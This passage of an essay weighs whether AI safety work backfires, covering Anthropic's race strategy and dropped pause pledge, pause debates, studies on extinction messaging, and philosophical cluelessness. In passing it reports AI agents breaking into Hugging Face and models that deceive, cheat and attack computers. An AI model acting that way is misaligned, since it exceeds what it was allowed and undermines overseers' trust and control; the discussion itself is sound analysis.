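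Amodei admits that the race to the top works better for the company in the lead, and that a company in the lead also speeds up the whole field. The newsletter writer Zvi responds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's strategy induces its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He considers this a poor trade-off because he thinks the best safety practice on offer is still woefully inadequate. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set a good example from second place. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a race driven by commercial incentives is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public.

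Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, defends the strategy in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025. He says too many of the people building AI either do not believe in the risks or do not mind them, so he rejects the common picture in which every company would like to slow down but none dares to go first. If Anthropic withdrew, he says, these people would be delighted to have a better chance of winning and easier recruiting. Even if everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies, he expects that progress would slow only slightly, because others would take up the investment and much of the talent. He would like things to go slower, but thinks the harm from losing safety-minded people would outweigh the benefit of the small delay. His wife is Anthropic's president and one of its founders, so he has a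 large financial interest in this conclusion.

His argument may well be right about leaving a race that already has many competitors, but it is weaker as a defence of starting the companies. There were fewer competitors in 2010 or 2015, and some of today's became serious only after OpenAI had shown what a language model could do. A founder in 2015 could not have justified starting a company by pointing to rivals that his own success would later bring into the field. However, Google and Facebook had both set up large AI research groups by the end of 2013 without being prompted by worries about AI danger, so there would probably have been a race of some kind anyway, perhaps some years later. Whether the founders did harm overall depends on how much later the race would have started without them, and on how well the world would have used the extra time.

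### Promises that give way

The most important promise in the original version of Anthropic's policy, quoted by PC Gamer, was to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic removed it on 24 February 2026. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes the company's explanation that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. An executive told *TIME*, as Semafor reported, that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". In a statement that Firstpost reported, Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

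This reasoning, which is close to Karnofsky's, has some merit. A careful company that stops alone gives up its influence and gains the world little time. But competitors were already moving fast when Anthropic made the promise in 2023, and anyone who relied on it was relying on the company to stop when stopping would hurt it most. According to Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely believe that it broke its commitments, and some now regard all such promises by AI companies as worthless. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by July.

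A broken safety promise does harm only if people have relied on it. A company may announce safeguards or publish a reassuring report on a new model, and legislators and the public may then conclude that somebody is dealing with the problem and put off a stricter law. If the company drops the safeguards when they become expensive, people are less protected than if it had promised nothing. Even an accurate report can reassure people without good reason, since many safety scores rise simply because models become more capable.

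Experiments in another field support the middle step, in which people relax. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2019), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, told voters, environmental activists and government officials about companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek tougher government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined. There is no obvious reason AI should be different, although a company's promise to prevent a catastrophe may be less believable than its promise to cut pollution.

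AI law so far fits this worry less well. Legislators in California, New York and Brussels started from the companies' voluntary frameworks and made parts of them compulsory. These laws are better than none, and they may have come sooner because legislators had a text to copy. But starting from the frameworks also let the companies shape the legal requirements. SB-53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and lets them change it if they publish and explain the change. Without the voluntary frameworks, there might have been a stricter law or none at all.

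Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay in which he announced the commitment on evaluators, wants voluntary standards and laws to go forward together. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that passing laws can take time and that AI is advancing very quickly. By November he was proposing legislation that would require audits and limit how fast companies may let AI systems improve themselves. A company that wanted voluntary promises to replace law would have little reason to propose this, though it might if it expected the rules to hamper its competitors more, an accusation Amodei says Anthropic has heard before. Voluntary promises may have had little legislation to delay in Washington, since President Trump rejected a slowdown within days of the September essay.

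### Talk of a race

Governments may also take up the competitive language that safety-minded people use. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University warned that an AI race, or even just describing AI development as one, could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance and could make conflict more likely. Someone who believes a rival is racing will see caution as a way of losing, and speed up. The rival notices and speeds up too, so the belief becomes true even if it was false at first.

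This has happened with weapons. In the 1960 American election John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap", the claim that the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in long-range missiles. By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was well ahead. It still built about a thousand Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union spent the rest of the decade catching up. Historians disagree about how much the false belief contributed, since both sides had other reasons to build.

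People who fear AI have used the language of a race from the start, as Altman did in his 2015 email. In his September essay, Amodei calls for coordination with China and slower progress at home, but he also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and insists that no slowdown should let Beijing overtake the United States. In November he repeated that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump answered the September essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

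Chinese suspicion of the essay is the kind of reaction that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared. But the export restrictions it endorses were real policy, and Beijing would have objected to them however Amodei had worded it. Competitive talk also did not prevent the two governments from reaching a modest agreement later that month on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded in November. It is also hard to believe that Washington and Beijing would have been indifferent to a technology of such military and economic value if safety researchers had described it more gently. The researchers' words probably mattered most in the early years, when few politicians had a view on the subject.

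### Whether a pause would backfire

Some campaigners conclude that everyone should stop. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Later that year a group of people who all thought AI dangerous debated the idea and, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, could not agree on what a pause meant, whether one was possible or whether it would help. Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, made the fullest case in that debate that a pause would increase the danger. She distinguished the pause that campaigners would like from the one that governments would actually adopt, and argued as follows about the second:

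1. Making AI safe depends on trial and error, as with any complex system. A pause would confine researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which developers could already control fairly well.
2. Some countries would refuse to join, or would join and cheat, because the economic and military gains are so large. Development would continue there.
3. Governments would restrict software and leave chip research alone, since chips have many other uses. The computing power that a given sum buys had doubled about every two and a half years, so it would grow 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty.
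4. When the pause ended, developers could use all of that computing power at once. AI systems would improve suddenly, and people would have little time to notice faults and correct them.

Belrose thinks almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from sudden jumps of this kind, which is why the last step matters so much to her. Her evidence for the first step is historical. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, safety researchers had nothing like a general AI system to study and worked mostly on theory. She thinks this work achieved very little and may have done harm by spreading misleading ideas. She also opposes a worldwide pause even if it would work, because a global authority strong enough to enforce it might become a permanent tyranny. In the discussion that followed, she put the chance of tyranny under such a pause at roughly 30–40%, and the risk of catastrophe from misaligned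 AI at only 1–2%.

Her conclusion depends heavily on those numbers. For someone who thinks the risk from misaligned AI is 1–2%, any pause has little benefit and almost any side effect will outweigh it, but someone who puts the risk at 20% could accept her whole account of the side effects and still want to try a pause. She also begins by placing the burden of proof on those who want a pause, because governments do not pause most new technologies. One critic replied that most new technologies carry almost no risk of catastrophe.

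Other critics said that Belrose was attacking a proposal nobody had made. They wanted national restrictions as a stopgap while governments negotiated an international regime that would allow systems shown to be safe, so the limits would never all be lifted at once. They cited the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and the ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer as examples of successful cooperation. Belrose replied that calling a pause a stopgap does not ensure that a treaty will follow. This seems to me the strongest part of her case, and it is a prediction about politics more than about AI. Her argument about chips is weaker than it looks, because a long ban on training larger models would also reduce the demand that funds the development of better chips.

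The pauses of 2026 test only parts of this argument. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had halted some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training its latest models until it was confident in new safeguards. Both pauses covered only OpenAI's own systems, and no government had ordered them. At Belrose's rate of improvement, chips become about 1% better value in two weeks, so a pause of that length cannot produce a dangerous jump. Her prediction about politics has held up better, since Trump refused to slow down, and Musk endorsed Amodei's essay but said that research itself was unlikely to slow.

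Amodei agrees with Belrose that a pause made little sense in 2023, but disagrees about the present. He thinks researchers could have learned little from the weak models of that time, and compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, which gives researchers plenty to study, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. At Belrose's rate, computing power per dollar would rise by about 32–74% over one or two years, compared with 16-fold in her ten-year case. Companies would also keep buying chips, so the true build-up would be larger, but a slowdown of this length would avoid the worst of her scenario. A slowdown would still need rivals to take part, and in November Amodei continued to call an outright pause infeasible and undesirable.

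### Attention and money

Warnings about extinction might also draw attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Researchers in AI ethics study problems such as biased decisions, faked images and invasions of privacy, while AI safety researchers concentrate on catastrophe. In 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. Häggström (2024), who sympathises more with the safety side, found in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from the ethics camp. He argues that if there is a fixed amount of attention for AI's dangers, one field's gain is the other's loss, but that both may gain if alarm about extinction makes people take those dangers more seriously in general.

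*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each causal step in the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In one version, such talk increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from those harms. But ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the alarm, and more investment need not reduce attention to present harms.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The experiments took place in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control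 group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how serious they would be.

Reading headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines affected their ratings of present harms. The adjusted P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

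| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
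| Seriousness | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Seriousness | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven results points towards distraction. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Participants in every group thought present harms more likely than extinction. But the experiments measured what people thought just after reading a few headlines, and the complaint about distraction is partly about years of news coverage and how officials and foundations use their time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the results leave those questions open.

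Häggström cites a 2023 study by Grunewald that tracked several measures of attention and resources for AI ethics after extinction warnings filled the news that spring. It found a substantial increase over the rest of the year, though ChatGPT's success could explain the increase as easily as the warnings. AI ethics and AI safety also have more in common than their quarrel suggests. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers and found shared concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

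Campaigners who talk about extinction may be wasting their effort. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such messages have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern rises more when people hear about threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, a campaign to prevent extinction would do better to talk about other threats, though it might then win laws that do little about extinction. Money meant for safety can also end up supporting other work. Open Philanthropy gave $30 million, set aside for reducing risk, as general support to an organisation that spent most of its effort on making AI more capable.

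### How well supported each route is

The best-supported claim is that safety worries helped create the frontier companies. The founders said what worried them at the time, and both Amodei and Karnofsky accept that safety-minded people at the frontier speed the field up, even though they have every reason to play this down. It is also well established that voluntary promises weaken under competition, since Anthropic gave competition as a reason for dropping one. Neither finding proves that safety efforts backfired. The harm from the added speed would have to outweigh the benefit of the safer practices these companies spread, and there are no good measurements of either.

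Promises and reassuring reports plausibly delay stricter laws, given the experiments on environmental rules, but the AI laws passed so far could support either view. Talk of a race also plausibly makes the race worse. The mechanism is familiar from the Cold War, though nobody can separate the effect of the words from the effect of the interests behind them. A long pause could plausibly backfire as Belrose describes if it covered only a few countries, did not restrict chips and ended abruptly. A short slowdown among the leading companies probably would not.

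Her fear that an enforced global pause would end in tyranny is speculative, since it depends on guesses about an institution that does not exist. The claim that extinction warnings take money and official attention from present harms is also speculative. Hoes and Gilardi fairly tested the simpler claim that such warnings make the public care less about those harms, and found little support for it.

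## Not knowing whether an effort helps or harms

Nobody has measured how often safety work does more harm than good, so a person choosing a job or a grant usually faces sign uncertainty: she does not know whether its overall effect will be good or bad. The effect of an effort is the risk people face if it goes ahead minus the risk they would have faced otherwise. She is uncertain about its sign if, for all she knows, that difference could be above zero or below it. How much she knows about the odds can vary a great deal:

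- With known odds, the evidence supports one probability and informed people agree on it. A surgeon about to do an operation that other surgeons have done thousands of times knows roughly how often it kills.
- With a rough best guess, she can name a probability, but she could not show that someone who named a somewhat different one was mistaken, and a little new evidence would move her.
- With no defensible odds, she can give only a range. Nothing favours one number in it over another, and it includes both odds at which the effort is a good bet and odds at which it is a bad one.

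A surgeon who knows the odds can't be sure what will happen to a particular patient, but she knows whether the operation is worth the risk. Someone with no defensible odds that an effort will help or harm doesn't know what will happen or whether the effort is worth the risk.

### How the average depends on the odds

The hypothetical effort described earlier would cut each person's risk of death from AI from 10% to 8% if it helped and raise it to 12% if it backfired. With a 60% chance of helping, the average risk is 9.6%. With a chance *p* of helping, the average risk in per cent is 8*p* + 12(1 − *p*), or 12 − 4*p*. The last column of the table assumes a world population of eight billion.

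| Chance of helping | Average risk | Change in percentage points | Change in expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10.4% | +0.4 | 32 million more |
| 0.5 | 10.0% | 0 | none |
| 0.6 | 9.6% | −0.4 | 32 million fewer |
| 0.7 | 9.2% | −0.8 | 64 million fewer |

If she can say only that the chance lies between 0.4 and 0.7, the expected result lies between 32 million extra deaths and 64 million fewer. Taking the midpoint, 0.55, would give an average risk of 9.8%, but it would treat every number in the range as equally likely, and if she has grounds for that, she has a best guess after all.

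The sizes of the two effects matter as much as the odds. Suppose a backfire would raise the risk to 14% instead of 12%. At a 60% chance of helping, the average risk is 0.6 × 8% + 0.4 × 14% = 10.4%, which is worse than the 10% risk of doing nothing. The effort breaks even only if its chance of helping is two in three. In general, if success lowers the risk by *a* points and backfire raises it by *b*, the break-even chance is *b* / (*a* + *b*). An effort that is more likely to help than to harm can therefore still raise the risk on average. People in the field who estimate whether their work helps or harms nearly always give the chance and leave out the sizes.

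### What people in the field estimate

In the 80,000 Hours interview, the host, Rob Wiblin, asked Karnofsky whether anyone could be 60% confident that a well-defined AI safety project would do good, or whether the chance was closer to 51%. Karnofsky thought it was "worse than 51/49" and put it at "50+ε%", where ε is a tiny amount. He expected people's estimates to move closer to 50% as they discovered more considerations.

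Karnofsky thinks most AI safety work has close to an even chance of doing harm, for several reasons. Research on detecting deceptive AI might excite people about a method that fails and draw them away from one that would have worked. A method that does work might help a would-be dictator, who could be more inclined than an AI system to cause suffering on purpose. Most safety work also affects policy somehow, and almost any policy either concentrates control of AI or spreads it. Concentrating control makes AI easier to supervise, while spreading it makes it harder for one group to seize power, so a change that reduces one danger tends to increase the other.

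These odds refer to the effect on everyone who will ever live. Wiblin suggested that over the next 20 to 50 years the odds for work on alignment, interpretability or security might be closer to 60/40, though he thought no effect at all was by far the most likely result. Karnofsky agreed that a narrower aim makes 60/40 more reasonable. He added that malaria nets would also come out near 50/50 if judged by their effects on all future generations.

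A chance of helping that is barely above 50% can still justify a great deal of work. In the invented example, a 51% chance lowers the average risk by 0.04 percentage points, preventing 3.2 million expected deaths. At the same odds, even an effort that could move the risk by only a thousandth of a point either way would prevent 1,600. But nobody can estimate such chances to within two points, and if the true chance were 49%, the effort would cause 1,600 expected deaths instead.

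Wiblin also found it odd to think that doubling all the safety work in the world would be only 51% likely to help. Karnofsky replied that noise shrinks as the sample grows, so many efforts together would do better than 51/49. If 100 equally large and independent efforts each had a 51% chance of helping, the chance that more of them helped than harmed would be about 54%. For 10,000 efforts it would be about 98%. But several of Karnofsky's reasons for doubt would apply to much of the field at once. If control by people turned out worse than control by AI systems, most work on keeping AI under human control would have backfired, however many projects there were.

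In *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, Elias Schmied (2026) put the chance that the AI safety field had been good overall so far at "maybe 60%", with "very low credal resilience", meaning that he would readily change the number. That is compatible with Karnofsky's figure for one person's work, since a field should do better than its average member.

*Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks* (MichaelStJules, 2021) quotes Luke Muehlhauser, who decided on grants at Open Philanthropy, as finding nearly every AI project he investigated about as likely to do harm as good. He ended up mostly paying for research that would improve his knowledge and for training people. Another participant in the discussion thought technical research was safer, and pointed out that Muehlhauser worked mainly on governance.

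All these estimates come from people who follow the field closely or earn their living in it, and who therefore have a motive to think it does good. Schmied argued in an earlier post, *A simple argument for trying less hard* (2026), that the effort itself also biases them, because someone who pushes hard towards a goal distorts the evidence to justify it and has less time to reconsider. Work on the distant future also gives no feedback that would correct her. He recommends keeping one's judgment sound and choosing work that allows a change of course, rather than doing nothing. If he is right about the bias, the people most committed to an effort are the least able to judge whether it helps or harms, and when one of them estimates 60%, the right figure may be 50%.

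### Two kinds of cluelessness

Philosophers discussed a more general form of this problem before anyone applied it to AI. James Lenman, in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), imagined a bandit in what is now southern Germany, about a century before the birth of Jesus. The bandit destroys a village but, on a whim, spares a pregnant woman who is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Almost any act that affects who is born has consequences that spread through the centuries and dwarf the ones the agent could foresee. Lenman was arguing against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. If he is right, a consequentialist almost never knows which act is right.

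Hilary Greaves replied in *Cluelessness* (2016) that many of these cases, which she called simple cluelessness, are harmless. Helping an old woman across the road changes the timing of other people's days, and so perhaps which children they conceive. One of those children might become a tyrant, but a tyrant is just as likely to result from leaving the woman at the kerb, because nothing connects helping with tyranny. The two possibilities cancel, so the agent can decide based on the effects she foresees.

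Complex cluelessness arises when there are reasons to expect one act's long-run effects to be better than another's, reasons to expect them to be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. For instance, saving children from malaria may change the size of the population, which economists and environmentalists would judge differently. These effects have known causes and directions, so we can't assume they cancel out. Most disputes about AI safety involve complex cluelessness. OpenAI's work on RLHF gave later researchers a method to build on but also helped make ChatGPT a commercial success, and no symmetry between these effects justifies treating them as equal.

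One way to describe someone in this position is with a set of probabilities, all permitted by her evidence and none singled out by it. Philosophers call these imprecise probabilities, and they differ from an exact 50%. Suppose that success in the invented effort would now cut the risk to 7.9% instead of 8%. For someone who puts the chance of helping at exactly 0.5, the average risk falls from 10% to 9.95%, which settles the matter in favour of going ahead. The same improvement isn't decisive for someone whose range runs from 0.4 to 0.7, because at 0.4 the average risk is still 10.36%.

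In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), Andreas Mogensen applied this to charitable giving using the maximality rule, which permits an option unless some other option has a higher expected value on every probability in the set. He compared a charity that distributes malaria nets with one that grants the wishes of seriously ill children. Once we count indirect effects over the very long run, he argued, our evidence doesn't make the nets better on every probability in the set. The rule therefore permits either gift, even though most people who try to give effectively would say that the nets do far more good. It also permits both making the invented effort and holding back when the chance of helping lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.7.

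The rule is awkward because it gives no answer if even one probability in the range falls on the other side of the break-even point from the rest. It would give no answer for a range of 0.49 to 0.9, for example, although nearly all of that range favours the effort. One could instead compare the middle of the range with the break-even point, but that requires definite endpoints, which people can seldom give.

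### The argument from unawareness

Anthony DiGiovanni extended this line of thought in 2025 in a series of posts called *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance*. His subject is an altruist who counts everyone's welfare equally, wherever and whenever they live. Such a person is unaware of the consequences of her acts in two ways. Some possibilities have never occurred to her. Others she knows only in outline, as when she thinks of "AI takes over" as one outcome although it covers futures that differ enormously in value. Ordinary expected-value reasoning requires a list of outcomes with a value for each, and she doesn't have one. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, sets out the argument as follows:

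1. To justify preferring one action to another for the sake of everyone's welfare, it isn't enough that the action follows a good rule of thumb. She needs some reason to expect that an ideal version of herself, able to add up all the consequences, would assign it the higher expected value.
2. If her understanding of the consequences is vague enough, she has no such reason. Any exact expected value she wrote down would be arbitrary, and so would an informal best guess about which action comes out ahead.
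3. Her understanding of the consequences of any two actions, across all of space and time, is that vague.
4. So she has no justification, on grounds of everyone's welfare, for preferring any action to any other.

The first two premises are about what counts as a justification. DiGiovanni thinks criticism would be most useful on the first premise and on the second's rejection of best guesses. The third premise is mostly about what people know. He defends it by pointing out that altruists have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their view of an intervention, and that nobody has experienced a world with machines far more intelligent than people, or a civilisation that has spread into space. He also thinks the considerations found so far are a biased sample, since people tend to notice the ones that interest them.

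DiGiovanni holds that, even if the argument succeeds, honesty, compassion and other values can still guide someone who has no idea whether her actions make the universe as a whole better or worse. His *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (2025) develops this into a method in which a person sets aside the moral outlooks that give her no verdict and follows those that do.

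The breadth of the conclusion is a reason to doubt it. *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* argues that it is hard to accept that an altruist has no more reason to learn about the world than to remain ignorant, because knowledge helps with almost any goal. DiGiovanni replies that knowledge also reaches people with bad aims. Advances in technology, for example, made factory farming possible. This shows that learning is risky in general, but not that the risk is anywhere near as large as the benefit for a given person on a given question.

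### Acting on the best guess

The most common reply to DiGiovanni is that people have to do something, so they should act on their best guess, however rough. DiGiovanni answers that having to choose gives no reason for either choice. He is right, but some of his critics give other arguments. Lewis argues that good forecasters beat chance on hard, unfamiliar questions about international politics, so the same habits of thought should do slightly better than chance at judging which actions do good, and that slightly better is enough. DiGiovanni replies that we have no direct evidence that intuitions about everyone's welfare track the truth. They may reflect biases in which possibilities occur to people, and he finds it unclear how to weigh that danger against the weak support from forecasting.

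Another argument appeals to consistency. Someone who cannot compare the hypothetical effort with holding back might trade the effort for holding back, then trade holding back for a slightly worse version of the effort. Neither trade would seem wrong to her, yet she would end up with something worse than what she started with. DiGiovanni points out that this assumes she must ignore her earlier choices when making later ones. If she remembers that she gave up the better version, she can refuse the second trade.

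In the 2021 discussion, a researcher who declared a personal interest in the question compared safety work to preparing for an unfamiliar board game. Two equally skilled teams have an hour with the rules. One team studies them and plans, while the other watches television. The planners have no feedback and some of their ideas may prove counterproductive, but anyone would bet on them. He thought a good deal of safety research is at least better than not thinking at all, such as working out what happens if a stray cosmic ray flips a single digit in an AI system's memory.

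MichaelStJules was not persuaded. He was most concerned about s-risks, which are futures containing suffering on an enormous scale. Research that brings an AI system's aims closer to human values might prevent extinction, but it would also give the system a concept of suffering, and a fault could make suffering its goal. He thought even a true and useful finding can do harm once published, because people with other priorities will use it. The researcher eventually suggested that some published work is safe on any reasonable view and some is not, and that the two of them mostly disagreed about how much of each there is.

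The game analogy is good for work whose effects stay close to its purpose. It is much weaker for founding a company or campaigning for a law, because rivals change their own plans in response. Preparation makes a team better at pursuing its aim, but doubts about AI safety are often about whether a particular aim, such as slowing down or staying at the frontier, is the right one.

### Judging the unknown effects by the known ones

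Another reply accepts that there are effects nobody has thought of, but holds that they give no reason to change one's mind, because the chance of unforeseen harm cancels against the chance of unforeseen good. William MacAskill, a philosopher who has written widely on the long-term future, takes this view of the accidents of who gets born, much as Greaves does of simple cluelessness. DiGiovanni objects that not knowing which way the unknown effects point doesn't justify treating them as exactly balanced. Each newly discovered consideration gives us evidence about those still undiscovered, he argues, so the next discovery would upset an exact balance.

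A reader replied that this was good news, since people who have information about the direction of their errors can correct for them. DiGiovanni answered that the information points in several directions at once and that it is unclear what correction to make. If so, his argument depends on the second premise, since someone who thinks best guesses are legitimate will make a best guess about the correction too.

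Schmied and DiGiovanni argued about this on 19 June 2026 in comments on each other's posts. Schmied's main doubt concerned efforts to promote wisdom, cooperation and altruism. DiGiovanni thinks that even these could backfire. One danger he has in mind is a commitment race, in which each party hurries to bind itself to a demand before the others can, and then cannot back down. Schmied had considered these dangers but remained sceptical that they could outweigh the obvious benefits.

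Their exchange under Schmied's list began with a footnote in which Schmied considered the idea that our world is a simulation and that most of our influence is on the world outside it. He set the idea aside, partly because a good outcome inside the simulation is probably good for the simulators too, whatever they want. DiGiovanni objected that nobody can know the motives of alien intelligences. Schmied replied that he found it hard to think of motives that would make good outcomes here bad for the simulators, and easy to think of ones that would make them good or neutral. DiGiovanni saw this as extrapolating from a tiny and biased sample of effects. Schmied acknowledged that he was sympathetic to extrapolation, but said only that we know more than DiGiovanni allows and that explaining why would take time, as it usually does when two people's outlooks differ so deeply.

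Schmied and DiGiovanni did not change each other's minds, and the simulation example made the question look stranger than it is. They could have argued instead about the founding of the frontier AI companies. In 2010, few of those warning about AI foresaw that their warnings would help recruit the people who would build it. This effect reversed, or at least badly weakened, the case for an activity that had looked plainly good. It supports DiGiovanni's claim that overlooked effects can be as large as the ones people plan for. It also shows that people do discover such effects, in this case within about a decade, and can then allow for them. Schmied has elsewhere doubted whether the most speculative considerations have ever reversed a conclusion in practice, and their exchange produced no example.

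In August the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Competition* offered prizes for the best criticisms of DiGiovanni's argument. It drew 76 essays, and the forum held a week of debate on them. The judges, one of whom was DiGiovanni, awarded several prizes but reported that none of the essays had significantly changed their minds. Given who was judging, that is weak evidence that the argument is sound, but it suggests that there is no simple refutation.

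### Setting some effects aside

In 2025, Sylvester Kollin and colleagues proposed bracketing, which would let a person base her decision on the effects she is not clueless about. A donor knows that a malaria net will probably benefit the child who sleeps under it, but she has no idea whether it will leave people a thousand years from now better or worse off. She brackets the effects on those people and gives the net for the sake of the child.

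Lenman anticipated the difficulty with such a rule. He imagined a commander choosing between two plans for the D-Day landings who knows almost nothing about how either will turn out, except that a dog will break its leg under one of them. Choosing the other plan for the dog's sake seems absurd when thousands of lives depend on the choice. If the child's life should count for more than the dog's leg, the reason must be something other than the size of the known effect compared with the unknown ones. Another problem, which DiGiovanni raises, is that the answer can depend on how one groups the effects. Grouping them by person, by moments of people's lives, or by regions of space may leave different effects outside the brackets, and he sees nothing in impartial altruism that picks out one grouping.

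Someone acting on a duty of rescue can answer both objections in a way that an impartial altruist cannot. The drowning child has a claim on the passer-by because she is in danger, and he does not owe her the best possible future for the universe. He may therefore save her without considering whether one of her descendants will be a tyrant. Lenman similarly concluded that the visible consequences of our acts matter to us as people with particular relations and responsibilities, whatever happens in the long run. The commander's case differs because the soldiers whose fate he cannot predict also have claims on him, and theirs are weightier than the dog's.

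For the same reason, only part of DiGiovanni's conclusion applies to a duty to rescue people from AI. Someone who wants to lower the risk of death for people alive now can ignore the simulators and the distant galaxies, but not a race between companies, a false sense of security or a law that fails to pass, because these affect the people she is trying to protect. Her question is then closer to the one Wiblin asked about the next few decades, and he and Karnofsky thought 60/40 was a tolerable answer to that.

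### Whether there can be a duty of rescue

There can be a duty to act when the odds are known, even if the attempt might do harm. Suppose that a child clinging to a rock has an even chance of surviving if everyone leaves her alone. Lifeguards know from long records that swimming out raises her chance to 80%, although in a few cases the rescuer knocks the child into the water. A lifeguard who stayed ashore for fear of knocking her in would have failed in his duty. He can't know whether he would help or harm this particular child, but that does not excuse him, since he knows that swimming out helps on average. The invented AI effort is a harder case, even if its chance of helping is known to be 60%, because it lowers a 10% risk by only 0.4 points on average and is quite likely to backfire. The expected-value test in *When Does 'Can' imply 'Ought'?* would still make the effort a duty if it required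 little sacrifice from the helper, unless the harm she might do counts for more than the harm she might prevent.

A strict duty is harder to defend when the odds are only a rough best guess. If someone has a strict duty to act, others may blame her for refusing, which implies that refusing would be unreasonable. Suppose an effort would do as much harm if it backfired as good if it succeeded, and she estimates a 45% chance of success where Schmied estimates 60%. He can't point to any mistake in her estimate, so he couldn't fairly blame her for declining to join. Someone who has thought honestly about it and does believe 60% has a reason of beneficence to help, but this is a looser duty, which leaves her free to choose another effort whose odds she trusts more. For example, after the incidents of 2026, checking that a cybersecurity test really is cut off from the internet is more clearly helpful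 than nearly anything else a safety worker can do.

When no odds are defensible, the expected effects can't ground a duty either to launch the effort or to hold back. But this assumes that nobody can find out more. Suppose a study could show in advance whether the effort would help, and the effort went ahead only if it would. The average risk would then fall by 2*p* points, which is 0.8 points if the chance of helping is 0.4 and 1.4 points if it is 0.7. The study is worth doing at every probability in the range, while the effort itself is worth launching at only some of them. Real studies are less conclusive, and DiGiovanni would add that they have unforeseen effects of their own. Still, someone who can't say whether she ought to launch an effort may be quite sure that she ought to try to find out whether it would help.

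## Harm one does weighed against harm one prevents

Someone who launches the invented effort with a 60% chance of helping can expect to prevent 96 million deaths and cause 64 million. The expected-value test subtracts the deaths caused from the deaths prevented, so it favours going ahead. Many moral philosophers think a death one causes should count for more than a death one prevents. On their view, a helper needs better odds than the expected-value test requires, and how much better depends on how much extra weight the deaths she causes should carry.

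### The driver and the tide

Philippa Foot published the standard case in 1984, and *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) calls it Rescue. A driver is hurrying to a beach to save five people from the incoming tide. The only route that will get him there in time is a narrow, rocky path, and a woman walking on it cannot get out of his way. He can drive over her and save the five, or stop and let them drown. Most people think he must stop.

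Part of the explanation is the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing, which holds that reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing an equal harm. The driver who goes on kills the walker, whereas by stopping he would only allow the other five to die. MacAskill and Mogensen, following the philosopher Shelly Kagan, think the doctrine is not enough, because rescuing the five is also something the driver does. Explaining why the rescue fails to make up for the killing also requires the harm-benefit asymmetry, the claim that reasons against harming are stronger than reasons to give benefits of equal size.

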